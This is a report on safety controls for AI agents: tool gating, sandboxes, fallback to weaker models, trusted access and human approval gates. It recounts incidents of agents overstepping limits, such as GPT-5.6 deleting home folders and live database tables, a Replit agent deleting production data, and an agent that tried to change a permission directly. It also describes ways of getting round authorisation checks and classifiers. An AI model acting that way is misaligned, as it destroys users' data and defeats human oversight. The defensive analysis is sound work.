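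Showing only the next tool in the chain accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The authorisation check prevented the remaining 25%, which came from 20 tasks that Iyer and Babu designed with a dangerous shortcut. Because the simulated agent obeyed every instruction it could, the attack figures measure only whether the dangerous tool was visible.

The value of λ affected task completion but not safety. At λ = 0.5 there were no unauthorised exposures, but the agent completed only 89% of tasks. The software repeatedly chose the dangerous shortcut, which the authorisation check blocked.

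#### Results with hosted models

Iyer and Babu then replaced the simple program with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. They compared only the last two methods, on the 80 tasks with a tempting dangerous tool. With risk-agnostic filtering, every model made the dangerous call in 25% of the attacks. With risk-aware gating, none did, and all still completed the tasks that required a high-risk tool. The number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, rose by 17% on average.

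Seven very different models all failed at exactly the same rate, which is suspicious. The test software forced a model to choose a tool wherever the model supported this, and risk-agnostic filtering may have shown only the dangerous one. If so, the models could not decline. The result confirms that a model can't call a tool it doesn't have, but it is poor evidence of how often a model would misuse a tool it can see.

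The protection also depends on who can set an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let hostile text set it, the rate of successful attacks rose from zero to 25%, the same as without the check.

Some of the conditions are also weak. In their list of tools, reading a file is enough to establish "deletion approved", so an agent could read a file and then delete it without anyone approving the deletion.

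### The GPT-5.6 file deletions

In July 2026, several Codex users reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, had deleted their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes some of these reports. Joey Kudish, a developer, said the model finished his task and then started a cleanup he hadn't requested. A second agent received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home folder, but he recovered them from backups. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, said the model ran destructive tests on a live database and cleared its tables.

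Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said on 16 July that OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). Most often, he said, the user had turned on full access, without a sandbox or an automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to change HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to create a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. That could happen if, for example, the cleanup command ran before the change to HOME took effect.

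With the default permissions, Codex could have changed files only in the project folder and in temporary folders. The faulty command would have failed, or Codex would have asked to run it outside the sandbox. The user's other documents would have survived unless she approved the command. A user who had started Codex in her home folder would not have had this protection, because the sandbox would have treated the whole folder as the project.

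The database needed a different limit, because database tasks usually require a connection. If the agent had been given a login only for a test copy, the destructive tests would have cleared only test data. With a read-only login for the live database, the tests would have failed.

Sottiaux gave no figures for how many people use each mode, so we can't tell from the reports how much full access raises the risk of deletion. OpenAI described such cases as extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. But the argument for a sandbox doesn't depend on how often they happen, because a sandbox would have blocked this command.

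Training a model to be careful is less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in programming tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did. It was also slightly worse at avoiding overwriting users' data in a test. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious in that test, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them.

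OpenAI later changed Codex as well as its advice to users. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Decoder, Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, and OpenAI has blocked one way of turning on full access by accident.

### Stalled tasks and permission creep

Some users turn a sandbox off because it gets in their way. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says he turned on full access because the agent couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts. He then lost about 240 gigabytes of data. Nobody has verified his account, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that frustrated users switch to full access. Full access was also one of the two options users had before Codex got a sandbox on Windows. The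 other, Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, was to approve nearly every command.

A strict limit can cause more harm than a looser one if more users turn it off. Suppose a user's expected loss is €100 a year with full access, €10 with a moderate sandbox and €5 with a strict one. If 5% of users turn off the moderate sandbox and 20% turn off the strict one, the average loss is €14.50 with the moderate sandbox and €24 with the strict one.

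A blocked action doesn't always end the task. When OpenAI's automatic reviewer denied a request to leave the sandbox, the agent found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

Users can also widen an agent's permissions gradually. Clicking "always allow" in a dialog prevents many later prompts, but the permission may remain long after the task that required it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) studied 21 deployed agent systems, 16 of which let users limit what an agent can reach. They found that "always allow" and session-wide approvals steadily widen these limits, and that no system had a principled way to narrow them again. They also describe a July 2025 incident in which an agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a production database. The sandbox had given the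 agent write access to live systems during a development task.

### General-purpose tools

Permission creep is especially dangerous with tools that can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Such a rule looks narrow, but a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs. One user had even allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. (Claude Code sets some broad rules aside when an automated reviewer takes over, which is a separate subject.)

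A shell, which runs any command the agent types, creates the same problem for risk-aware gating. Iyer and Babu's 100 tools each do one thing, so their software can show the tool for reading a file and hide the one for deleting it. With a shell, the agent uses the same tool for both. Hiding the shell would make a programming agent nearly useless, because it needs the shell for much of its work, but showing it would also allow deletions.

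For such tools, it is better to limit what the commands can affect. A sandbox lets the agent run tests and search files through the shell but prevents it from changing anything outside the project. Exceptions should cover only commands with a few known effects. In OpenAI's (2026) account of how its staff use Codex, for example, the agent can run three commands from a server management program outside the sandbox without approval. All three only display information.

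### Restoring permissions

A permission should return when the reason for withholding it no longer applies. In the auditor example, this might be when the manager has confirmed both the recipient and the attachment. A statement from the agent or in an email that she has done so isn't enough. Iyer and Babu therefore accept an authorisation only from a trusted source, such as the user's explicit confirmation or a check by the system itself.

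The permission should also cover no more than the user confirmed. In Iyer and Babu's model, a fact remains established until the task ends, and "recipient confirmed" doesn't specify which recipient. If a task involved two emails, confirming the first recipient could unlock both. A safer approval would name the address and the file and expire once the email is sent. Similarly, when a command fails in Codex's sandbox, the user can approve running that command outside it, and the sandbox stays in place for the rest of the task.

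Who should restore a permission depends on who would bear the harm. A user can reasonably restore an agent's access to her own files, but not to a database that her colleagues also use. At OpenAI, employees can approve some actions outside the sandbox, once or for the rest of a session, but administrators have ruled out full access through settings that employees can't override. Similarly, the finance manager could give the agent its email tool back, but she couldn't authorise it to attach the second sheet if company policy lets only the data protection officer approve disclosing bank details.

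## What happens when a request is handed to a weaker model?

Taking away an agent's tools limits its actions, but the model's knowledge can also cause harm. An agent without network access can still write working code for breaking into a hospital's computers. For requests like this, a developer can leave the tools in place and switch to a weaker model.

A classifier, a smaller AI system trained to recognise certain topics, screens each request. If it flags one, the software runs the same request on a less capable fallback model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the check covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. An agent can therefore trigger a switch by opening a document, even if the user's message is harmless. The fallback model also has safeguards and may block the request.

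### When a weaker model reduces the harm

A fallback reduces harm only if the weaker model is below the dangerous level in the domain concerned. That depends on the domain as well as the model, as Anthropic's rules for four of its models show. Fable 5 and its update Fable 5.1 are more capable than the Opus models, and Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5. The table shows which model takes over a flagged request:

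| Type of request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing attack code | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both good and harmful uses, such as virology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Some work on building the most advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

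Anthropic considers Opus 5 a safe enough substitute in biology because it is worse than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to new discoveries, but in cybersecurity Opus 5 itself needs a fallback.

The Opus models block attempts to extract their reasoning outright. Anthropic doesn't explain why this category differs, but falling back to a weaker model would probably prevent little of the harm. The concern is distillation, where a competitor trains its own model on Claude's output and may release it without safeguards. Reasoning from a slightly weaker model is still useful training material. Blocking also has little effect on ordinary users, since they can still ask the model to explain an answer.

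How much weaker the fallback has to be depends on the possible loss. As before, let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the loss if the stronger model answers a harmful one, and B the loss from refusing a harmless one. Suppose the fallback model still causes a fraction r of the harm and preserves a fraction v of the usefulness. The average losses are:

- refuse: (1 − p)B
- fall back: prL + (1 − p)(1 − v)B

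Falling back to a weaker model is better than refusing when prL < (1 − p)vB. With p = 1%, L = €10,000, B = €50 and v = 0.8, r must be below about 0.4, so the weaker model has to remove at least 60% of the harm. If the possible loss is €1 million, it has to remove at least 99.6%, which a model only somewhat worse at designing viruses would not do.

This comparison holds only if the user stops after a refusal. Opus 4.8 is also available on its own, so a user whom Fable 5 refuses can send the same message to Opus 4.8 directly. In that case, an automatic fallback adds no danger, and the remaining harm comes from having released the weaker model at all.

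Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 provides some evidence that the fallback works as intended. Where the classifiers trigger, Fable 5's test scores are similar to those of Opus 4.8. These scores reflect what an ordinary user would get and don't measure what someone could get by trying to evade the classifiers.

OpenAI's first fallback of this kind had a less obvious gap between the two models. In February 2026 the company began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, its newest programming model, to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the new model as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning it may remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this but couldn't rule it out.

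The system card compares the new model with GPT-5.2-Codex, the programming version of GPT-5.2. The two scored the same on a set of professional hacking puzzles. On a test of exploiting known flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90% and the older one 87%. OpenAI had judged the older model too inconsistent for the "High" level. If GPT-5.2 was similar, rerouting requests to it probably made long attacks harder to run reliably, but did little to prevent a single successful exploit.

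### Fallback controllers in engineering

Control engineers have a related design, the Simplex architecture, for machines such as aircraft and robots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a primary controller that performs well but is too complex to verify fully, and a backup controller that continuously computes a safe command. A monitor checks for an imminent breach of a safety limit, and decision logic chooses which controller's command to carry out.

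Engineers trust the backup because they have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any "recoverable" state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes these states from "admissible" ones, in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a drone flying towards a wall needs 3 metres to stop. At a distance of 1 metre, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because no controller can stop it in time.

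The system must therefore switch to the backup early. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the most that the state can change between two checks. If the system checks the drone every 0.1 seconds, the drone can travel 0.5 metres between checks, so the backup takes over at 3.5 metres instead of 3.

A weaker language model is a different kind of backup because OpenAI and Anthropic have test results suggesting that it can't do certain dangerous things, but no proof that it acts safely. It is no more careful than the stronger model and may make more mistakes with a user's files. Switching to it therefore helps against misuse of a model's abilities but not against accidents. The person asking may also rephrase a request to get past the classifier, a problem the drone's sensors don't have when detecting a wall.

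Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace the proof that a Simplex backup is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The safeguards on a fallback model similarly check its answers. However, there is no calculation for whether an explanation of a virus will help someone build a weapon, as there is for whether two aircraft will collide.

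### The safety margin in Fable 5's classifiers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to flag more requests than necessary. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, which was then the fallback for every flagged topic. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the release and being downgraded. The same question soon worked normally.

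Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the reasoning with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests, which could serve either purpose, are in the middle. Requests that are very likely harmless form a safety margin on the benign side of the dual-use requests, and the classifier catches these too in case some are harmful.

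Dual-use requests are common in biology because useful research often involves dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Someone developing a weapon can describe the work as this kind of research.

The margin has the same purpose as the extra half metre for the drone, but its width is a matter of judgement because nobody can measure how far a question about proteins is from a question about weapons. The margin also has to be wide when the possible loss is extreme. Suppose falling back to the weaker model costs a harmless user €10 in lost usefulness and prevents nearly all the harm from a malicious one. If that harm could reach €1 billion, the stronger model should answer only when the chance of misuse is below one in 100 million. If the classifier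 can't distinguish requests that safe from requests with a one-in-a-million chance of misuse, it has to send both to the weaker model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked, planning to narrow the classifier later. Waiting for a more precise classifier would, by its estimate, have delayed general access by weeks or months. The decision favoured programmers and office workers, who got the new model at once, over biologists, who mostly got the old one.

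Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August it reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its own testing. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly stay with Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

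The 85% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, or whether the classifier now misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no false negative rate with the announcement.

### Switching in the middle of a task

A mistaken fallback does more damage in a long task than in a single question because the switch persists. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifier may flag the request again if it is still in the conversation at that point, so Anthropic advises editing the message first.

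Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one step in 1,000, independently each time. An agent working through a 200-step task would then have an 18% chance of being switched to the weaker model. When that happened, the weaker model would do about half the task on average. The figure of less than 5% of sessions may therefore understate the disruption for people who use agents for long tasks.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains to developers how a fallback model takes over when a classifier flags a request. If the classifier interrupts an answer, the fallback model can continue from the unfinished text. If several agents work together, only the one with the flagged request switches models, so agents on the same task can end up differing in ability. An interruption can also cut off a tool call partway, and developers have to remove the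 fragment before the task continues.

The weaker model can still use the stronger model's earlier work. Suppose a user asks Opus 5 to look for security flaws in a hospital's software, which Anthropic allows, and then to write code that exploits the most serious flaw. The second request goes to Opus 4.8, but the conversation already contains Opus 5's list of flaws. The two models together may be more dangerous than Opus 4.8 alone, so testing Opus 4.8 on its own isn't enough to show that the fallback is safe.

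Users can turn off automatic switching to a weaker model. The conversation then pauses after a flagged request, and the user can edit the message or choose to send it to a weaker model. A pause makes sense when a poor answer would do serious damage, for example while an agent is restructuring a database. But it could stop an overnight task until morning. Developers who connect to Claude through its programming interface (API) get a refusal by default and have to set up any fallback themselves.

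Users may also have to pay when the classifier wrongly blocks a request. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for the input if the classifier blocked a request before the model had produced any output. It now charges for such blocks in biology, distillation and language-model development, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, but it also applies to a biologist whose harmless question is flagged.

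### Should users know about a downgrade?

At first, some GPT-5.3-Codex users were switched to GPT-5.2 without being told. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, a paying user wrote that on 12 February Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the response. He also reported that the problem came back after he verified his identity.

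One user's log can't show how often this happened, but OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms the rerouting. At the time of writing, only a test version of the command-line program showed a notice, though OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small part of its traffic and acknowledged that some of the rerouted work would be unrelated to cybersecurity. In the *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that false alarms were locking people out of a model they had already been using.

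The missing notices at OpenAI seem to have been a gap in the software, whereas Anthropic designed one of Fable 5's restrictions to be secret, according to press reports. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model quietly weakened its answers to requests about developing the most advanced language models.

Anthropic's current system card describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. According to its list of changes for 11 June, an earlier version described the safeguard's initial form, and Anthropic has since changed how the safeguard behaves. Willison (2026) copied the original passage, which said that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not switch to another model.

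Instead, Anthropic planned to make the model less effective, possibly by rewriting the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adjusting a small number of its parameters. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After a day of protests from researchers, it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

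In its statement, which Willison also quotes, Anthropic argued for secrecy on the grounds that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, it said, can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Suppose someone has 50 ways of phrasing a forbidden request, and the classifier misses one of them. If he sees a notice after each failed attempt, he knows to try the next phrasing, but without notices he has to work out for himself whether each answer is any good.

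Secretly handing a request to a weaker model slows misusers most in fields where mistakes take longest to detect, but it also harms honest users most in those fields. A misuser can test attack code in minutes by running it, but may need weeks in a laboratory to find out that a biological protocol is subtly wrong. Similarly, an honest programmer may notice poor code quickly, while an honest biologist could waste weeks on a bad protocol without suspecting the model.

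Hidden downgrades also make the classifier harder to correct. Anthropic uses reports of mistaken fallbacks to refine its safeguards, but users can't report a downgrade they don't know about. Outsiders can't check a claim that a hidden safeguard has few false positives. Researchers who test models may unknowingly publish results for a model that was deliberately made to perform below its ability. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told his followers that such a model was "categorically misaligned".

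The case for telling users about a downgrade is stronger than the case for hiding it, at least when the downgrade is automatic and many affected users have done nothing wrong. If 0.03% of ten million requests are downgraded, 3,000 answers are weakened. A notice can name the model that answered and the broad category, such as "cyber" or "bio", without identifying the words that triggered the classifier. Providers can also make probing slower and more expensive by charging for blocked requests and watching for accounts that make many of them.

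OpenAI has since moved away from automatic rerouting. For GPT-5.6, it describes an additional safety check that delays a flagged request and shows the user a message that it may take longer. If the answer passes the check, it continues. In some cases the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but Codex doesn't switch to it silently. After many risky requests, the extra checks can temporarily apply to everything the user sends to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests about other subjects.

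Developers who use OpenAI's most cyber-capable models through its API get an error instead of being switched to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can also temporarily withdraw access if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. If a developer's software doesn't give each user a separate identifier, one person's requests can make the whole organisation lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only that person, after warnings and a review by its staff.

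### Trusted access

Notices don't solve the problem for researchers whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. A better classifier can help only up to a point, because people with opposite aims can use the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer fixing her own software or from someone preparing to break into another company's.

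Trusted access programmes use information about the person to resolve what is unclear from the request. In February 2026, OpenAI let individuals regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and let companies apply on behalf of whole teams. Security researchers who needed more capable or less restricted models could ask for an invitation.

The same request is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a verified account. Suppose one flagged request in 1,000 from unknown accounts is malicious, but only one in 100,000 from verified security firms. If the possible loss is €1 million, the expected damage per request is €1,000 for an unknown account and €10 for a verified firm. If refusing a harmless request loses €50, it makes sense to refuse or downgrade the unknown account's request and answer the verified firm's.

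Developers now often release their most capable models to vetted users first, or only to them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it gave selected cyberdefenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic has since opened a programme for life science organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer risky requests and offers it only through Daybreak, its programme for vetted users.

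These programmes favour people who work for established organisations. Anthropic's life sciences programme is for organisations, so an independent biologist may have no way to get the stronger model's help with virology. OpenAI acknowledged that verification "may not be a good fit for everyone" and planned to shift from judging whole accounts towards judging individual requests. Verifying identity also shows only who holds an account, and an employee can still misuse her access or have her login stolen.

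Approval also doesn't determine what an agent may do with the answers. A verified security firm may have permission to test one client's network but not a neighboring one, and a capable model can attack either. OpenAI therefore tells approved developers to check each proposed tool call against the agreed scope before it runs, and to hold ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them.

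## How does a pause for human approval work?

An approval gate holds a tool call until a person accepts or rejects it. The software has to preserve the agent's work while the person decides, and then run exactly what they approved.

Approval gates are among the most common safety measures in commercial agents. Of the 21 deployed systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed in April 2026, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, although the survey's detailed table names only 13 of them. Research has paid the subject less attention, with only five of the 59 academic papers in the survey proposing such a mechanism. Wang and colleagues treat the wide use of approval as evidence that it is more reliable than automatic checks, but the count only shows what companies chose to build. (How well reviewers catch dangerous actions is a separate question.)

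### What triggers a request

A gate first needs a rule for when to ask. Wang and colleagues found six kinds of trigger, which would treat the email to the auditor differently:

| Trigger | Example | Would it hold the email to the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Claude Code's default mode | Yes |
| The action leaves the sandbox | Codex | Only if sending email requires leaving the sandbox |
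| The estimated risk exceeds a threshold | Cursor, a programming tool | Only if the estimate takes the file's contents into account |
| The action matches a list of dangerous patterns | Claude Code's list of blocked commands | Only if the list covers account numbers |
| The user's own rules | GitHub's Copilot CLI | Only if she has written a rule for attachments |
| The agent's confidence is low | Microsoft Agent Framework | Probably not, since an agent that overlooked the second sheet has no reason to be unsure |

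The survey is inconsistent about risk-based triggers. It lists Cursor as using one, but elsewhere it describes approval that adapts to risk as an academic idea that no deployed system has adopted.

### From the tool call to the decision

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the approval gate in the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer can require approval for every use of a tool or write a short function that decides from the call's arguments whether to require it. One sample function requires approval for an email only if the subject line contains the word "refund", so it would let the auditor's email through whatever the attachment contained.

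Suppose the finance manager's company requires approval for every email with an attachment. The email to the auditor then goes through these steps:

1. The model requests the email tool, with the auditor's address, a message and the customer report as arguments.
2. The toolkit checks the approval rule and looks for an existing decision on this call. It finds none, so it records an interruption instead of sending the email.
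3. The run pauses, and the company's application receives a list of pending calls, each with the agent's name, the tool and the arguments.
4. The application saves the run's state to a file or database and sends the manager a request.
5. The manager approves or rejects the call, and the application adds her decision to the saved state.
6. The application resumes the same run. If she approved, the toolkit sends the email and the model receives the result.

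Because the state is in storage, the wait can last for days without the program running. OpenAI warns that the saved state includes data from the developer's application, so a password in that data would end up in the database too. If the developer changes the agent's tools or instructions during a long wait, the saved state may no longer work. OpenAI therefore recommends storing a version number with the state.

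The application should also log the decision. According to *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, the log should include who decided, what she decided, and when she received and answered the request. If the customers' bank details later turn up outside the company, the company can check whether anyone approved sending them.

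### Running the approved action once

Resuming is harder when the agent writes a program that calls several tools. *How Code Mode works*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes an approval gate for such programs. Suppose the program creates an invoice and then emails it to a customer. When the program tries to send the email, Cloudflare's software logs the email as pending and stops the program. After approval, the software reruns the program from the beginning, because the isolated environment where it runs keeps nothing between runs. Without precautions, the rerun would create a second invoice.

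Cloudflare's software therefore keeps a numbered log of every tool call, with its arguments and result. In the second run, the log already contains the call that created the invoice, so the software returns the recorded result instead of creating another invoice. When the program reaches the approved email, the software sends it.

If a call in the second run uses a different tool or arguments from the call with the same number in the log, the software ends the run with an error. This stops a program from getting approval for one email and sending another. It can also stop a harmless program, for example if the email includes the current time, so developers have to record such values once and reuse them.

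A crash can still leave it unclear whether an action, such as sending an email, took place. The software marks a call as "executing" before it starts and as "applied" once it has recorded the result. If the machine fails in between, the call stays marked "executing" whether or not the email went out. Cloudflare doesn't let an approval resume a run in this state.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes how an agent can retry a request for dashboard access without creating a duplicate. If the agent gets no reply, it can send the identical request again, and the receiving system returns the original tracking number. If a tool lacks this protection, someone should check whether the action took effect before trying again.

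Rejecting an action doesn't undo the steps before it. If the manager rejects the email, Cloudflare's software ends the program but leaves the invoice in place. A separate rollback can reverse earlier steps, but only for tools whose developers have written code to undo them. So when several steps belong together, such as closing one account and moving its balance to another, the gate should come before the first step.

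### What the reviewer needs to see

The simplest approval prompts Wang and colleagues found only ask whether to allow an action. Other systems show the raw command, explain why it may be risky, or compare a file before and after the change. The most informative displays usually accompany file edits and whole plans. Prompts to approve a single command are the most common kind, and they typically show one line of text.

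A summary written by the agent isn't enough. In the auditor example, the agent might write "Send the third-quarter report to the auditor, as you asked". That is true, but if the agent overlooked the bank details, its summary won't mention them. If a hostile instruction in a file has misled the agent, its summary may also mislead the manager. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which deals with customer-service agents, therefore has the guard write the confirmation from the proposed action and the current data.

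The raw tool call isn't enough either if it contains only a file name, so the request must also describe the file's contents. A complete request to the manager might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | The auditor's address, which is outside the company and matches the one in the audit contract |
| Present state | The auditor has not yet received any customer's bank details from the company |
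| Exact change | Send one file with two sheets: sales totals, and the names, addresses and account numbers of 2,000 customers |
| Reason | The manager's instruction, word for word, followed by the agent's explanation, marked as the agent's |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the email after it leaves |

The current state matters most when an action changes something that already exists. A request to raise a customer's credit limit to €50,000 is routine if the limit is now €45,000 but alarming if it is €5,000.

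*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends that the request quote any restriction the user set, so that she doesn't have to remember it. The request should also describe the action and its relevant history in one statement. "Email summary.txt to the auditor" sounds harmless, whereas "Email the auditor a summary that the agent made from customers' bank records" lets the manager see what she is deciding. She should be able to open the logged events behind that statement, and the request should point out gaps, such as a file of unknown origin.

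AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* would also include the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the run. For a long task, this can be hundreds of pages. AWS therefore advises developers to save the full record before notifying the reviewer, make it available where she makes her decision and highlight the main facts.

### What makes an approval valid

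An approval should come from a person with authority over the action, cover one exact action and have a time limit. It should also lapse if the action or the relevant circumstances change before the software acts.

Vuppala describes an agent that exceeded its authority during a test. His team had built it to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried within seconds to change the permission directly.

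In Vuppala's design, the agent has no credential for making the change. After the right person approves the request, a separate service makes the change, using the details in the approval record instead of anything the agent reports. The record is worthless if the agent can press the approve button itself. For riskier actions, he recommends a confirmation that an agent can't produce, such as a biometric check.

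Approving an action is separate from answering an agent's question about it. *Authorization Closure Graph* gives the example of an agent that asks a customer why she wants to cancel. Her answer supplies a missing fact, but the guard must still show her the exact cancellation and its consequences. Only the reply "CONFIRM" authorises it, and each confirmation allows one execution.

#### Why approval for one recipient must not cover another

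Suppose that at 10:00 the manager approves the email to the auditor, including the bank details, because the audit covers individual accounts. The message bounces because the auditor's mailbox is full. The agent finds an address for the auditor's assistant in an old email and proposes sending the file there instead.

The guard should treat the second email as a new action and ask again, even though the agent is still working on the same task with the same file. The manager agreed to give the bank details to one person, and the assistant may since have moved to another firm.

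The guard can enforce this with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from data that changes if any part of the data changes. When the manager approves the email, the guard computes a fingerprint of the tool's name, the recipient, the message and the contents of the file. It computes the fingerprint again just before sending, and executes the call only if all of these conditions hold:

- the new fingerprint equals the approved one
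- the approval has not expired
- nobody has used the approval before.

The assistant's address produces a different fingerprint, so the guard holds the email. The fingerprint must include the file's contents as well as its name. Otherwise, if a colleague added a sheet of salaries to the report at 10:05, the salaries would go out under the manager's approval.

OpenAI's toolkit normally ties an approval to the identifier of a single call. But an application can record the decision as "always approve", which covers every call to that tool for the rest of the run. If the manager's application recorded her approval of the email to the auditor this way, the agent could send the same file to a journalist without further approval. The wider permission is saved with the run's state, so it still applies after a pause.

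#### When circumstances change

An action can become wrong during the wait even if the action itself doesn't change. Suppose an agent proposes paying an invoice on Monday, a colleague pays it on Tuesday, and the manager approves the agent's request on Thursday. The software described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call and restores it after approval, so its parameters can't change. This guarantees that the agent pays the amount the manager approved, but the company would still pay the invoice twice.

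Cloudflare's log can cause a similar problem. By default, the second run reuses the results of the first, so a program that checked on Monday whether the invoice was unpaid still gets Monday's result when it resumes on Thursday. To prevent this, the payment service has to check the invoice again immediately before paying. Vuppala's design includes such a check, and pauses the process for review if the employee who asked for access has since left the customer's account, even though the approver has signed off.

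An approval's expiry time should depend on how quickly the relevant facts can change. Approval to pay an invoice might last a day, while approval to buy shares at the current price might last a minute.

### The reviewer's options

According to Wang and colleagues, most systems offer a choice between yes and no, plus a way to remember the answer. Some offer more. The manager could respond to the auditor's email in these ways:

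| Option | Example | Useful when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve once | Send this file to this address | The action is right as it stands | She has to answer again for the next email |
| Approve a class | Send any file from the "audit totals" folder to this address until 31 October | Similar harmless actions will follow | Someone puts a sensitive file in the folder |
| Edit | Remove the second sheet, then send | She can see the correction | Her edit introduces a new mistake |
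| Reject with a reason | "The auditor needs only the totals" | The agent can make the correction | The agent misunderstands the reason |
| Pass to a second person | Ask the data protection officer | She lacks the authority or knowledge | The task waits longer |

When the manager approves a class of actions, they decide once, when granting the permission, instead of before each action. AWS advises limiting such a permission to a specific command, resource or form of argument, and making it revocable. High-risk actions should either not qualify or require a new confirmation at set intervals. AWS rules out permissions that cover all future uses of a tool without limits on the arguments, which would include "always approve" for email.

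Editing a call is less common, but LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer change a call's arguments before approving it. The guard should check the edited call again, because a person can also mistype an address. The agent also needs to be told about the change, as it does when the guard masks data.

A rejection is more useful when it includes a reason. The JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains how to send the model a message along with the rejection. The agent can then revise its call, as it can after feedback from the guard. Without a reason, it might treat the email tool as the problem and try to upload the same file to a shared folder.

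### Approving single actions or a whole plan

Approving every action separately takes a lot of time. If a task has 40 steps and each approval takes two minutes, the reviewer spends 80 minutes. If she instead reviews the plan for ten minutes and then approves only the four irreversible steps, she spends 18 minutes.

A plan can also show steps that look harmless individually but add up to a breach, such as exporting a customer list and uploading a file to a sharing site an hour later.

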